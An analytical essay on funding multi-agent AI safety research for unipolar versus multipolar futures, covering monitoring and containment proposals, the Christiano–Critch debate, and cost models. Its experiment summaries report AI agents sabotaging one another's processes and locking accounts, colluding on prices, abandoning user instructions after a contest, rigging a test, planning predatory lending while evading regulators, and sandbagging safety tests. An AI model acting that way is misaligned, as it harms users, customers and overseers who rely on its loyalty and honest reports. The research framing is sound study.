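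Researchers can make the results more realistic by using real money and real machines. *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), will include a physical space called the Arena, which ARIA expects to open in early 2027. AI agents there will run organisations that trade with one another, operate machines and sell real products. The Arena will still be a small economy built for testing, but its customers and equipment will be real.

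Simulation as a method doesn't need several owners. A company could use it to find out how errors spread among its own agents, with the advantage that it could test the exact models it planned to release, which it couldn't do with a rival's unreleased agents. Whether the findings depend on having several owners varies with the failure being studied. If one company owned every boat on the lake, it could simply set a catch limit. The simulation of eight countries is useful mainly if several states could still fight one another.

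### Identity, reputation and monitoring

A third approach is to build shared systems that agents use to deal with one another, or that people use to monitor them. Hammond and colleagues compare this infrastructure to the protocols that made the internet work and later made it secure.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper behind the 2026 call for proposals, sets out one of the most detailed plans. It uses the term "patchwork" AGI for a generally intelligent network of limited specialists. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, although none could do the whole job alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks partly because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks. If a network gradually became generally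 intelligent, people might not notice.

One plan is to have agents trade in a market with controlled connections to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls the degree to which such a market and the outside world can affect each other "permeability". A sealed market would be safe but nearly useless, because its value comes from what the agents do for people outside. Every connection that makes the market useful could also let a dangerous system escape.

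Each agent in the market would have an unforgeable ID linked to a legally verified owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, the agent would have to deposit a bond. If an independent AI judge found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. Agents that broke the rules would lose their reputation and, with it, their access to the market.

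Other measures apply to the whole population of agents. If the number of transactions jumped, a circuit breaker would raise the cost of each one, then limit the fastest agents and, if necessary, pause all nonessential activity. Monitors would look for groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information, or that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone. Such a group might be the beginning of a patchwork AGI.

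Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network like this might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than they can see what goes on inside a model. So far this is only an aim, and the paper describes several ways the plan could fail. Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers pay extra for a safety certificate. Human overseers might also receive more requests from agents than they can check. The plan also needs somebody to keep agents from trading elsewhere.

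Scaling Trust has a more openly multipolar aim. ARIA imagines many agents that each represent their owner faithfully, "as opposed to an all-powerful, all-knowing AI". It wants those agents to use cryptography and secure hardware to negotiate and check one another's claims. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* says the programme should let agents make contracts without intermediaries, which could help preserve pluralism. Such contracts are valuable if no intermediary is both powerful and trusted, but in a unipolar future the dominant power could enforce contracts itself, and might not allow any that it couldn't control.

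A single developer would want some of this infrastructure for its own copies. It would need IDs to trace which copy made a mistake, circuit breakers to stop a runaway process, and monitoring to catch groups that behave strangely. It can install all of these without anyone's permission. Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on unplanned networks partly because a developer that builds AGI out of parts can include safeguards from the beginning. Bonds and legal ownership would add little, since a company gains nothing by fining itself. Reputation is also less useful, because identical copies should all be about equally trustworthy.

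### Several owners or several powers?

Different people's agents could still cheat one another, fix prices or spread an attack under a single dominant power, so research that needs several owners doesn't necessarily need a multipolar world. The table gives a rough judgement of how useful each kind of work would be in three situations, only the last of which is multipolar.

| Work | One owner with many copies | Many owners under one dominant power | Several comparable powers |
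|---|---|---|---|
| Helping agents with one goal to coordinate | High | High | High |
| Detecting collusion against a supervisor | High | High | High |
| Stopping errors and attacks from spreading | High | High | High |
| Circuit breakers and population-level monitoring | High | High | High, but hard to impose |
| Legal identity, reputation and bonds | Low | High | High, but hard to enforce |
| Commitments that work without an outside enforcer | Very low | Low | High |

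Only the research in the last row is specific to multipolar futures. It includes safe Pareto improvements between rival powers, ways to check a rival's promises, and research on how to keep AIs from locking in incompatible demands. Some narrower projects in other rows are also specific to these futures, such as simulations of AI-run crises between states, or monitoring that rival governments would accept without trusting each other.

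Companies will probably pay for much of the work in the top row. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) explains the commercial reason. Several copies of a model working in parallel can finish a job much faster than one, and Anthropic found that parallel work cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90%. But the copies can get in one another's way, for example by editing the same code. In August 2025, engineers mostly dealt with this by writing a fixed role for each copy. Epoch AI predicted that within a year or two developers would instead train models to divide the work themselves, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all advertised jobs for people with multi-agent expertise.

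This is good evidence about agents that share an owner or a developer. Epoch AI was much less sure about agents from different laboratories with competing interests. Training agents to work well together isn't necessarily safety research, because the same skills might make them better at colluding against a supervisor. Hammond and colleagues also expect companies to build the communication protocols that make agents more useful, but too few tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents.

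For a funder hedging against a multipolar future, the relevant group of researchers is therefore smaller than the multi-agent field. Nobody has counted this group, but if between a quarter and a half of the 20 to 25 people in the narrow field worked on problems in the bottom row, it would have had roughly 5 to 12 people in 2025, far fewer than the 50 in the earlier calculations. Including outside game theorists and arms-control experts who help would again raise that number, perhaps by a lot.

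## If every system were aligned with its own user, what would remain to be done?

Research on deals between rival powers could be unnecessary even in a multipolar future. If every AI did what its owner wanted and was capable enough to see how to get it, the AIs might work out the deals themselves. Single-agent alignment would then be a substitute for multi-agent safety, and each advance in it would make additional multi-agent research less valuable. But the two could also be complements, because a promise between two AIs is of little use if either might ignore its owner. In that case, better alignment might make research on promises more valuable.

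*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents negotiating relief flights after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two national governments and a logistics company. The charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep its costs down. All four agents could serve their principals perfectly and still fail to agree, leaving the medicine in a warehouse. But human negotiators have the same conflicts and often reach a deal, so the need for specialised research depends on whether aligned AIs would do at least as well without it.

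### Keeping up with an unaligned AI

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave one of the best-known reasons for optimism in his 2019 essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%. If people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties should end up with about 1% on average, leaving people as a whole with about 99%.

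This relies on the assumption in the title, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. They must also be able to use that influence later for whatever they decide they want. Many strategies seem easy to copy. For example, if the unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the money in its owner's account.

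Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. He thought the most important was that alignment might be difficult, because people without aligned AI have no means of copying an unaligned AI's strategy. People are also fragile, so an unaligned AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equally frightening threat to make in return.

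If the assumption holds, single-agent alignment provides much of the protection people need from unaligned AIs in a multipolar future. It does much less to protect them from one another, because the argument is about shares of influence. Two rivals who copy each other's best moves will both keep their shares, but if the best move is to build more weapons, they end up with two large arsenals and perhaps a war. Christiano expected groups with different aims to approach outcomes that couldn't be improved for everyone at once, but he acknowledged that failed bargaining, the subject of much multi-agent safety research, might prevent this.

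### Disasters without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In the main one, the "Production Web", companies buy software that can manage their staff, and those that don't automate fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing start trading mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Their products are so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that customers are being harmed. By the time people are sure something has gone wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

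Critch retells the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. Competition pushes every version to the same ending. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not stop the Production Web.

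In the "Flash War" scenario, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but so would a relationship between the countries that depended less on threats.

Critch still sees a use for alignment against such processes. He recommends both giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure between agents, and he considers the two approaches complementary.

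### Would an aligned company join in?

Christiano objected in the comments that the Production Web seems to require misaligned AI. A company's shareholders want to benefit from it, and an aligned AI running the company could compete as hard as anyone else and still pass the proceeds on to them. If oxygen were running short, the AI would put as much effort into securing oxygen as into building factories, and it would explain the situation to the board.

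Critch replied that the board might have told the AI not to. In his version, the AI chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what they want. Competitors drop these meetings to save time, so the board drops them too, even though the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to slow down, but none manages to arrange it.

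Christiano considers an AI that keeps its board happy in the short run while drifting away from what the board really wants a central example of misalignment, so part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and small shortfalls worry him. An AI that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time will still make about 100 wrong ones in a million. Another participant suggested that the real disagreement was over how hard the check-ins would be. The board's problem is mostly competition if a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, and mostly technical if a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

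They also disagreed about how much influence a group would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the group's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (A simple compound-growth calculation gives about a third.) Critch accepted that the long-run cost is small, but expected ruthless organisations to gain an important advantage early on. For instance, a faction within one country might favour faster, fully automated firms, and a rival country might then copy them to avoid falling behind. Christiano asked why the ruthless firms would be faster, when people who care about human welfare can also invest to gain influence. Critch's examples didn't really answer that question.

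Other participants argued that aligned AIs could solve the remaining problems for us. Even if the first aligned AIs were bad at cooperating, their owners could ask them to design ones that cooperate better. The AIs would also have a reason to become more cooperative, because an AI that can inspect another's code can commit to cooperating only if the other will too. It loses little if the other refuses and gains a lot if it agrees. Honest AI advisers could also warn the leaders of the great powers that a war or an unregulated race would kill them. There are few enough great powers to negotiate, and they are rich enough to pay for safety and still stay ahead of everyone else.

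Leaders might not know when to trust their AIs' advice. They might see that the AIs are excellent at most things and wrongly conclude that the AIs are also excellent at avoiding wars. The AIs could then recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith. One participant thought an AI capable enough to be given that much authority shouldn't be so bad at predicting a catastrophe. That is plausible, but leaders would still need a way to check, such as testing how their AIs handle conflict in simulated crises, and designing those tests is multi-agent safety research.

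Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about the Production Web as Critch first described it. In that story, the companies' real objectives are opaque by-products of training, so their AIs aren't fully aligned with anybody. Critch's case is stronger for systems that are aligned well enough to sell but not well enough to run unsupervised, which companies are likely to have for some time.

Even Christiano thought some work would remain. He expected coordination between reasonably aligned AIs to be much like coordination between people, and thought improving existing institutions was generally more valuable than research on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Someone who agrees with him might fund diplomats and lawyers instead of computer scientists. Critch also valued work on institutions, but thought technical ideas could change how people cooperate. He estimated at least a 10% chance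 that a race between two or more cultures to give up control of their technology would cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a unipolar takeover.

### Does alignment mainly bring deployment forward?

When Critch scored research areas in 2020, he gave some work on single systems very low marks, partly because he thought it would mostly make companies release powerful AI sooner.

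Suppose a company will release an AI agent as soon as it makes fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 tasks. The agent would reach this level in three years without extra research on single systems, and in two years with it. It is equally reliable at release in both cases, but in the second case the world has had one less year to prepare for large numbers of interacting agents. Progress on single systems would then not improve multi-agent safety and might even harm it.

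Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so making reliability easier to achieve would lead them to release safer agents. He pointed out that the firms in the Production Web make this trade-off when they adopt less well-aligned technology because it can do more. Critch answered that there is still a threshold, set by what is good enough for the system's owner, which may be far below what is good enough for everybody else.

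Neither of them had data. Both effects are probably real, and their relative size may depend on the kind of research. For example, a method that makes agents reliable enough to sell brings deployment forward more than a method for detecting a rare, hidden form of disloyalty, because few customers would notice the disloyalty.

Another reason Critch steered new people away from single-agent alignment was that rich companies already want their systems to do what they are told. He stressed that he wasn't asking existing alignment researchers to leave, but he thought the next researcher would do more good by working on how AI-powered companies and countries could bargain with one another. Christiano worried that the companies would try hard to make their systems obey and still fail.

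### Teams that behave worse than their members

Experiments can now test part of this dispute. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to one AI agent and to a team of agents built from the same model. In ten of them, the agents acted as consultants who had to write a business proposal. Each of these came from a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so the profitable answer was often the harmful one. The other two involved writing software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

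An AI judge scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains its models on. For the software, the researchers measured ethics by the share of recommended articles that contained misinformation and the share of sepsis cases the program missed. They ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

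With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than the single agent. The gap was especially large when a bank asked how to make more money from consumer loans. In a shorter account of the work, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team of agents proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and it planned to minimise regulators' attention. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

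The single agents refused more often, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but this explained only about 22% of the gap. The gap also appeared when people, rather than the AI judge, rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They gave the teams' work an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' work 0.72.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and offer two explanations. A manager divided the job into pieces, and an agent that had to search the web or project revenue didn't consider the proposal as a whole. Some agents did raise ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever they were sent.

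The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a newer model, Opus 4.5, this gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so a better model didn't always fix the team. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had low ethics scores both on its own and in teams. GPT-5-mini often failed to write emails in the right format, so its teams were simply less effective. The safer conclusion is that a good result for one agent doesn't guarantee a good result for a team, not that teams are less ethical in general.

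The study also measures something slightly different from alignment with a user. The team served the bank's request for higher profits better than the single agent did, but it lost some of the restraint that the developer had trained into the model. If "aligned" only means "does what its owner asks", the team was arguably more aligned, which is a good reason not to expect that kind of alignment to protect anyone else.

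### Copies with conflicting orders

Agents on a consulting team share a goal, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment on agents with different goals. The researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

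All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's processes, locked one another's accounts and disguised their own code. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never ended. With the much more capable Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those runs one agent had locked the others out before the truce.

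Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning individual systems. The 98% doesn't fit easily with this, because something about Mythos 5 made it much better at ending the conflict, and nobody has shown that it was training aimed at groups. Still, an agent that attacks first and apologises later is reassuring only if the attack can be reversed, which is true of locking an account but not of launching a missile.

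Some of the truces also meant that agents stopped doing what their users had asked. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The agent that had to use Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Most users would be happy with that outcome in a software dispute, but a government might be much less happy if its AI conceded a border dispute because it lost a contest it had helped to design. Two AIs that are strictly loyal to their owners may therefore find it harder to make peace than these agents did, unless the owners have agreed in advance to accept such a procedure.

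A pricing experiment is more worrying for anyone who hopes alignment with users will be enough. Three to eight agents sold the same product, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Every agent did what its user wanted, and customers would have paid higher prices as a result. Making the agents more loyal to their users wouldn't help. Training them to obey competition law might, but then they would be aligned with society's rules as well as with their users.

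Agents that had to share a limited system also flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million and the system accepted 117. Truong, Huang and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that such problems call for rules and institutions as well as better models. A quota would probably have fixed the flooding, but rival states would first have to agree on one and find a way to catch cheats.

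Better models do seem to help with problems that are mainly about thinking clearly. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Ordinary progress seems likely to mostly solve this problem.

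### One persuasive teammate

The most hopeful evidence for substitution is that good behaviour may spread from one agent to another. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two teams of five agents play a ten-round game. In an ordinary round, each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for more, which makes defecting tempting. Before each round, teammates take turns arguing for a choice and then vote.

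A team of agents running unmodified Qwen3-14B, a small downloadable model, cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Hsing and colleagues then trained a copy of the model on arguments for cooperation written by a stronger model. With one of these "seed" agents among four ordinary ones, the team cooperated in 62.2% of rounds, and with five seeds, in 95.6%. The seeds' arguments mattered, since a single seed that could vote and name its choice but not argue for it raised cooperation to only 38%. In larger teams of 10 or 15, one seed produced almost complete cooperation.

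If this worked outside games, nobody would have to align every agent in a multipolar world. A few well-trained ones could bring the rest along. But several of the other results are less encouraging:

- The habit fades. Teams with one seed that had reached 92.6% cooperation fell to 64.3% after an ordinary agent replaced it.
- Seeds are much weaker when agents meet in pairs. In a simulated economy of 100 agents, ordinary agents completed about 35% of their trades with one another without seeds, and still only 38% when half the population were seeds.
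- Bad behaviour spreads too. One agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation in a team of another model from 62% to 13%.

The study's most striking result is a trade success rate of 91.5% compared with 21.6%. These figures compare a population in which every agent had the special training with one in which none did, so they don't measure contagion.

The seeds are also a questionable example of single-agent alignment, because Hsing and colleagues trained them specifically to persuade teammates to cooperate. A copy of the model trained on general reasoning problems had no such effect, and even a team made up entirely of those copies cooperated in only 31% of rounds. The study therefore suggests that multi-agent safety might take little work, since a few seeds can influence a whole team, but not that ordinary alignment makes that work unnecessary.

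Rival powers would also have good reason to keep seeds out. In the game, a seed persuades its teammates, who share its interests. If an American agent tried to persuade Chinese agents to cooperate, the attempt would look much like an attack, and defences against harmful persuasion would probably stop helpful persuasion too.

### From one owner to rival powers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that one research team set up, usually with copies of a single model. Shen and colleagues say they studied teams with a common goal, not competitors. In the experiment with three programming languages, the agents could ask a human to resolve the disagreement, and any human in charge could have picked a language. Rival governments have no such person to ask. Their AIs would also come from different developers and might misread one another more often than copies of one model do.

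That makes laboratory successes hard to extend to rival powers. The failures carry over somewhat better, because rivals have most of the same problems and also have opposing interests. Each power would also use large teams of agents internally, so the weaknesses Shen and colleagues found could affect every side at once. For example, the agents planning a military exercise might never read a warning from the agent studying how the other side would react.

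Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses several experiments of this kind to argue that alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems needn't be aligned as a group. He acknowledges that none of the experiments shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. This leaves Christiano's position open. Groups may misbehave only because their members were already slightly misaligned, and better members might fix the problem, as Opus 4.5 did in two settings out of three. No experiment on real models can rule this out, because nobody has a perfectly aligned model to test.

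Real incidents are ambiguous for the same reason. In 2026, developers and a government institute reported that AI agents in tests had coordinated in ways nobody had authorised. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks being in a group made the agents behave worse in at least one case, since some justified continuing by pointing out that others were too. But he notes that the agents probably had to be misbehaving already to find one another, and that it isn't clear how much alignment training they had received.

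Anderson also describes a tradeoff that better training of single agents may not remove. Agents that defer to their colleagues work well together but are easier to draw into collusion, while agents that stick to their own task are harder to corrupt but more likely to start a fight like the one over programming languages. A developer that tests one agent at a time might fix one of these problems and make the other worse without noticing. This is one of the better arguments that the two kinds of research complement each other, and it applies even if one company owns all the agents.

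### How much carries over?

The earlier formula treated the two kinds of work as independent. To allow for substitution, suppose that a fraction *s* of every single-agent researcher's effort also helps in a multipolar future. The value of the field's work becomes

*V* = *p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) *a* ln(*sx* + *y*),

where *x* and *y* are again the numbers of people on the unipolar and multipolar sides, *p* the chance of a unipolar future and *a* the relative value of a multipolar doubling.

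In the earlier example, *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5, *x* = 550 and *y* = 50. If half of single-agent effort carries over, a multipolar future already benefits from the equivalent of 0.5 × 550 + 50 = 325 people. One more person on the multipolar side adds 0.2/325, or about 0.0006. One more on the unipolar side adds 0.6/550 for a unipolar future and 0.1/325 for a multipolar one, or about 0.0014 in total. The next multipolar hire is therefore worth 0.44 times as much as the next unipolar one, compared with 3.7 times as much when nothing carries over.

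If a multipolar future needs both kinds of work, and neither can replace the other, the last part of the formula can instead be (1 − *p*) *a* (0.5 ln *x* + 0.5 ln *y*). One more person then adds 0.1/50 on the multipolar side and 0.7/550 on the unipolar side, so the multipolar hire is worth about 1.6 times as much. (This is a mild version of complementarity. More single-agent work doesn't raise the value of the next multipolar hire, but no amount of it can make up for having nobody on the multipolar side.)

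The table adds some values in between, and one for Critch's worry that work on single systems does slight harm by bringing deployment forward.

| What single-agent work does for a multipolar future | Value of the next multipolar hire relative to a unipolar one | Best split (unipolar/multipolar) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight harm: 20 people cancel out one multipolar researcher | 14 | 71/29 |
| Nothing | 3.7 | 75/25 |
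| 10% carries over | 1.5 | 83/17 |
| 18% carries over | 1.0 | 92/8 |
| 50% carries over | 0.44 | 100/0 |
| Both kinds are needed | 1.6 | 87.5/12.5 |

The multipolar side loses its advantage once about 18% of unipolar work spills over to it, because 18% of the 550 unipolar researchers' work equals that of about 100 multipolar researchers. Above 25%, the best number of multipolar specialists is zero. Spillover also makes neglectedness nearly irrelevant. If the multipolar side had only 10 people instead of 50, its next hire would be worth 18 times as much as a unipolar hire if there were no spillover, but only 0.49 times as much if spillover were 50%.

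A funder can be right about the odds and the headcounts and still choose the wrong side by misjudging how much of the work on single systems carries over to problems among many. Nobody has measured this, and the evidence differs by problem. Much of the work probably carries over to failures that better models already reduce, such as ignoring a teammate's facts or, in some settings, dropping ethical concerns when a team divides up a job. Much less seems likely to carry over when each agent loyally serves a different owner, as with price-fixing or threats between states. Some of it may even make those problems worse, since a more obedient AI is a better tool for a price-fixing seller.

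A single average for *s* can hide this. Suppose multipolar problems fall into two equally important groups with 25 specialists each, and that half of single-agent effort carries over to the first group and none to the second. In the first group, the next specialist is worth about 0.27 times as much as a single-agent researcher, compared with about 3.2 times as much in the second. Choosing the right multi-agent problem could therefore matter more to a funder than deciding how much to spend on multi-agent work overall.

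## Which research keeps its value however many powerful systems there are?

For a funder who wants only polarity-robust research, a project should help in both a unipolar and a multipolar future and do no serious harm in either. Harm needs a separate test because averaging across the two futures can hide it. If both futures are equally likely, a project that cuts the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points in one and raises it by two in the other lowers the risk by one point on average, but it is not a safe choice for the funder.

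The nearest precedent is Critch's 2020 scoring of research areas. He labelled each area with the simplest combination of people and AI systems it applies to, but gave it only one score for helpfulness, so the scores don't show how much an area's helpfulness depends on who holds power.

Research meant for single systems tends to lose more of its value in a multipolar future the more it depends on cooperation between developers. In a unipolar future, only one owner has to use a result. In a multipolar future, it may be enough for each developer to use it on its own systems, but sometimes every developer has to adopt it, or two rivals have to use it on each other.

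### Interpretability and lie detection

Interpretability could let the owner of a dominant system check whether the system is hiding its intentions while someone can still stop it. In a future with many powerful systems, developers could check their own systems the same way without anyone else's permission, so this part of interpretability's value doesn't depend on how many systems there are.

Interpretability might also help rivals trust one another, which Critch thought could be its most important use. Organisations that rely heavily on AI may become opaque to each other, and agents often cooperate more easily when they can partly see how the others work.

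Suppose the United States tells China that its military AI will never strike first. To check this, Chinese inspectors would need access to the model, a tool that both sides trust, and proof that the model they examined is the one in use. Access is probably the hardest to get, because the inspectors would be looking at what a spy would want to steal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even joint work on verification methods could expose sensitive information. Such work could also reveal properties of a model that its developers didn't know about, and so advance a rival's capabilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists several technical problems that researchers would have to solve before countries could prove such claims to each other. So interpretability could let rivals verify each other's systems, but only if they grant access.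 In a future with one dominant system, outsiders might want to inspect it too, but its owner would have even less reason to let them.

The main danger is that some methods for reading a model can also change it. With representation engineering, a developer finds the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens it. The same technique can make a model more deceptive. For now it requires access to the model's internals, so only developers and people who download open models can use it.

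Lie detection has a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* suggests that honest answers may share an identifiable structure. If so, a supervisor who doesn't know the right answer could still tell whether a model believes what it is saying. According to Arb Research, such detectors could also catch models that deliberately do badly on safety tests.

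Methods that make an AI honest with its own leaders keep their value however many powerful systems there are, because any power would want them. A power negotiating with a rival might not want its AI to reveal how much it was prepared to concede, so methods that make an AI honest with everyone depend on rivals adopting them together.

### Oversight and testing

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Anthropic compares the problem to teaching a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. The student may learn to give answers that earn high marks while knowing they are wrong. One remedy is to train a model on people's imperfect judgements, have it help them make better ones, train the next model on those, and so on.

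Every developer of very capable AI will face the problem of supervising it, so a solution would be useful in both futures. But good supervision may need expensive experts or slow evaluation procedures. An owner without rivals has time to use them, but a developer that is a few months behind might skip them. The method's value in a future with many powerful AIs therefore depends on how many developers do so.

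Dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model could do things like help build a biological weapon, probably gains value as developers multiply. When there are many powerful systems, tests show which ones need safeguards. A single dominant system leaves only one to test, and the results matter only if its owner acts on them. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) argues that every model above some absolute level of danger needs safeguards, not just the most capable. He adds that the level can rise as society becomes better protected, but shouldn't rise merely because someone has released a stronger model. Models from a developer six months behind the leaders therefore still have to be tested. Rival governments could also use shared tests to agree on limits.

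Developers can also learn from tests that they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also reacted to their opponent's last move. If companies behave like this, a public ranking of capabilities could lead those that are behind to take more risks. A test that reports only whether a model has crossed a danger threshold would reveal less about who is ahead.

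### Theories of agents and values for a sovereign

Agent foundations research should keep its value, since a theory of what agents are ought to apply to any number of them. Critch gives an example of why such a theory might need to be very precise. If people carry out an AI operation a million times, each instance has to be 99.99994% safe for them to be even 55% sure that none ends in disaster. The same calculation applies whether the million agents are copies with one owner or have different owners.

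The theory could still lose most of its value if it shows that safe AI needs a completely different design from today's neural networks. A developer with a lead of several years could start again, but one with a lead of four months probably couldn't. Critch also worries about misuse. For example, a very good account of how people make decisions might help advertisers control public opinion.

Value specification for one sovereign system, which means deciding what values an AI that ran the world should have, depends on a unipolar future more than any other agenda does. A mistake in that future might be permanent because nobody would be strong enough to correct it. The work is less useful in a multipolar future because no government is likely to install a constitution for humanity that its rival wrote.

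Some of the work would keep its value. Rivals might share one AI system under a treaty, and Critch and Krueger note that methods that help one person understand a system can easily help many. Critch rated computational social choice, which studies algorithms for turning many people's preferences into a group decision, 7 out of 10 for helpfulness. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses a version of value specification for a world of rivals, in which developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Current training doesn't always make models follow such documents.

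### Cost matters more when there are many developers

Gleave, of the research non-profit FAR.AI, says that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". Misuse is the clearest case, because someone planning an attack will look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

Suppose a cheap safety method would prevent 40% of some risk, and each developer has a 98% chance of adopting it. A costly method would prevent 80%, but each developer has only a 70% chance of adopting it. If developers decide independently, and a single developer without the method cancels its benefit, the expected reduction in risk is the percentage the method would prevent multiplied by the chance that every developer adopts it.

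| Method | One developer | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 39% | 36% | 27% |
| Costly | 56% | 13% | Under 0.1% |

The costly method is better with one developer and much worse with five, but this depends on the kind of risk. If each developer causes its own share of the harm, as with ordinary accidents, the costly method prevents 56% of that harm however many developers there are. Low cost is therefore especially important when the risk is misuse or a single runaway system that could cause a global disaster.

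Competition may also make each developer less willing to accept what is often called the safety tax, the extra burden of deploying an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that are more likely to win a commercial prize if they go faster, but that also add to a danger that threatens them all. In the model, each lab weighs only part of that danger against its own gain from speed. That part shrinks as the number of labs grows, so each lab races harder.

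In Gan's illustrative scenario, three labs are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance only to 53.6%. A shared limit on the computing power spent on making models more capable lowers it to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from another group's scenario, so these figures aren't forecasts. They suggest that safety research that everyone adopts could still leave most of the risk if nobody slows down.

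At present, adoption is largely voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the arrangement as companies policing themselves. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. All six signatories are American, so the accord doesn't directly address less safe models from other countries.

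*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In this model, subsidising the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make the race safer unless they care much more about safety than their competitors do.

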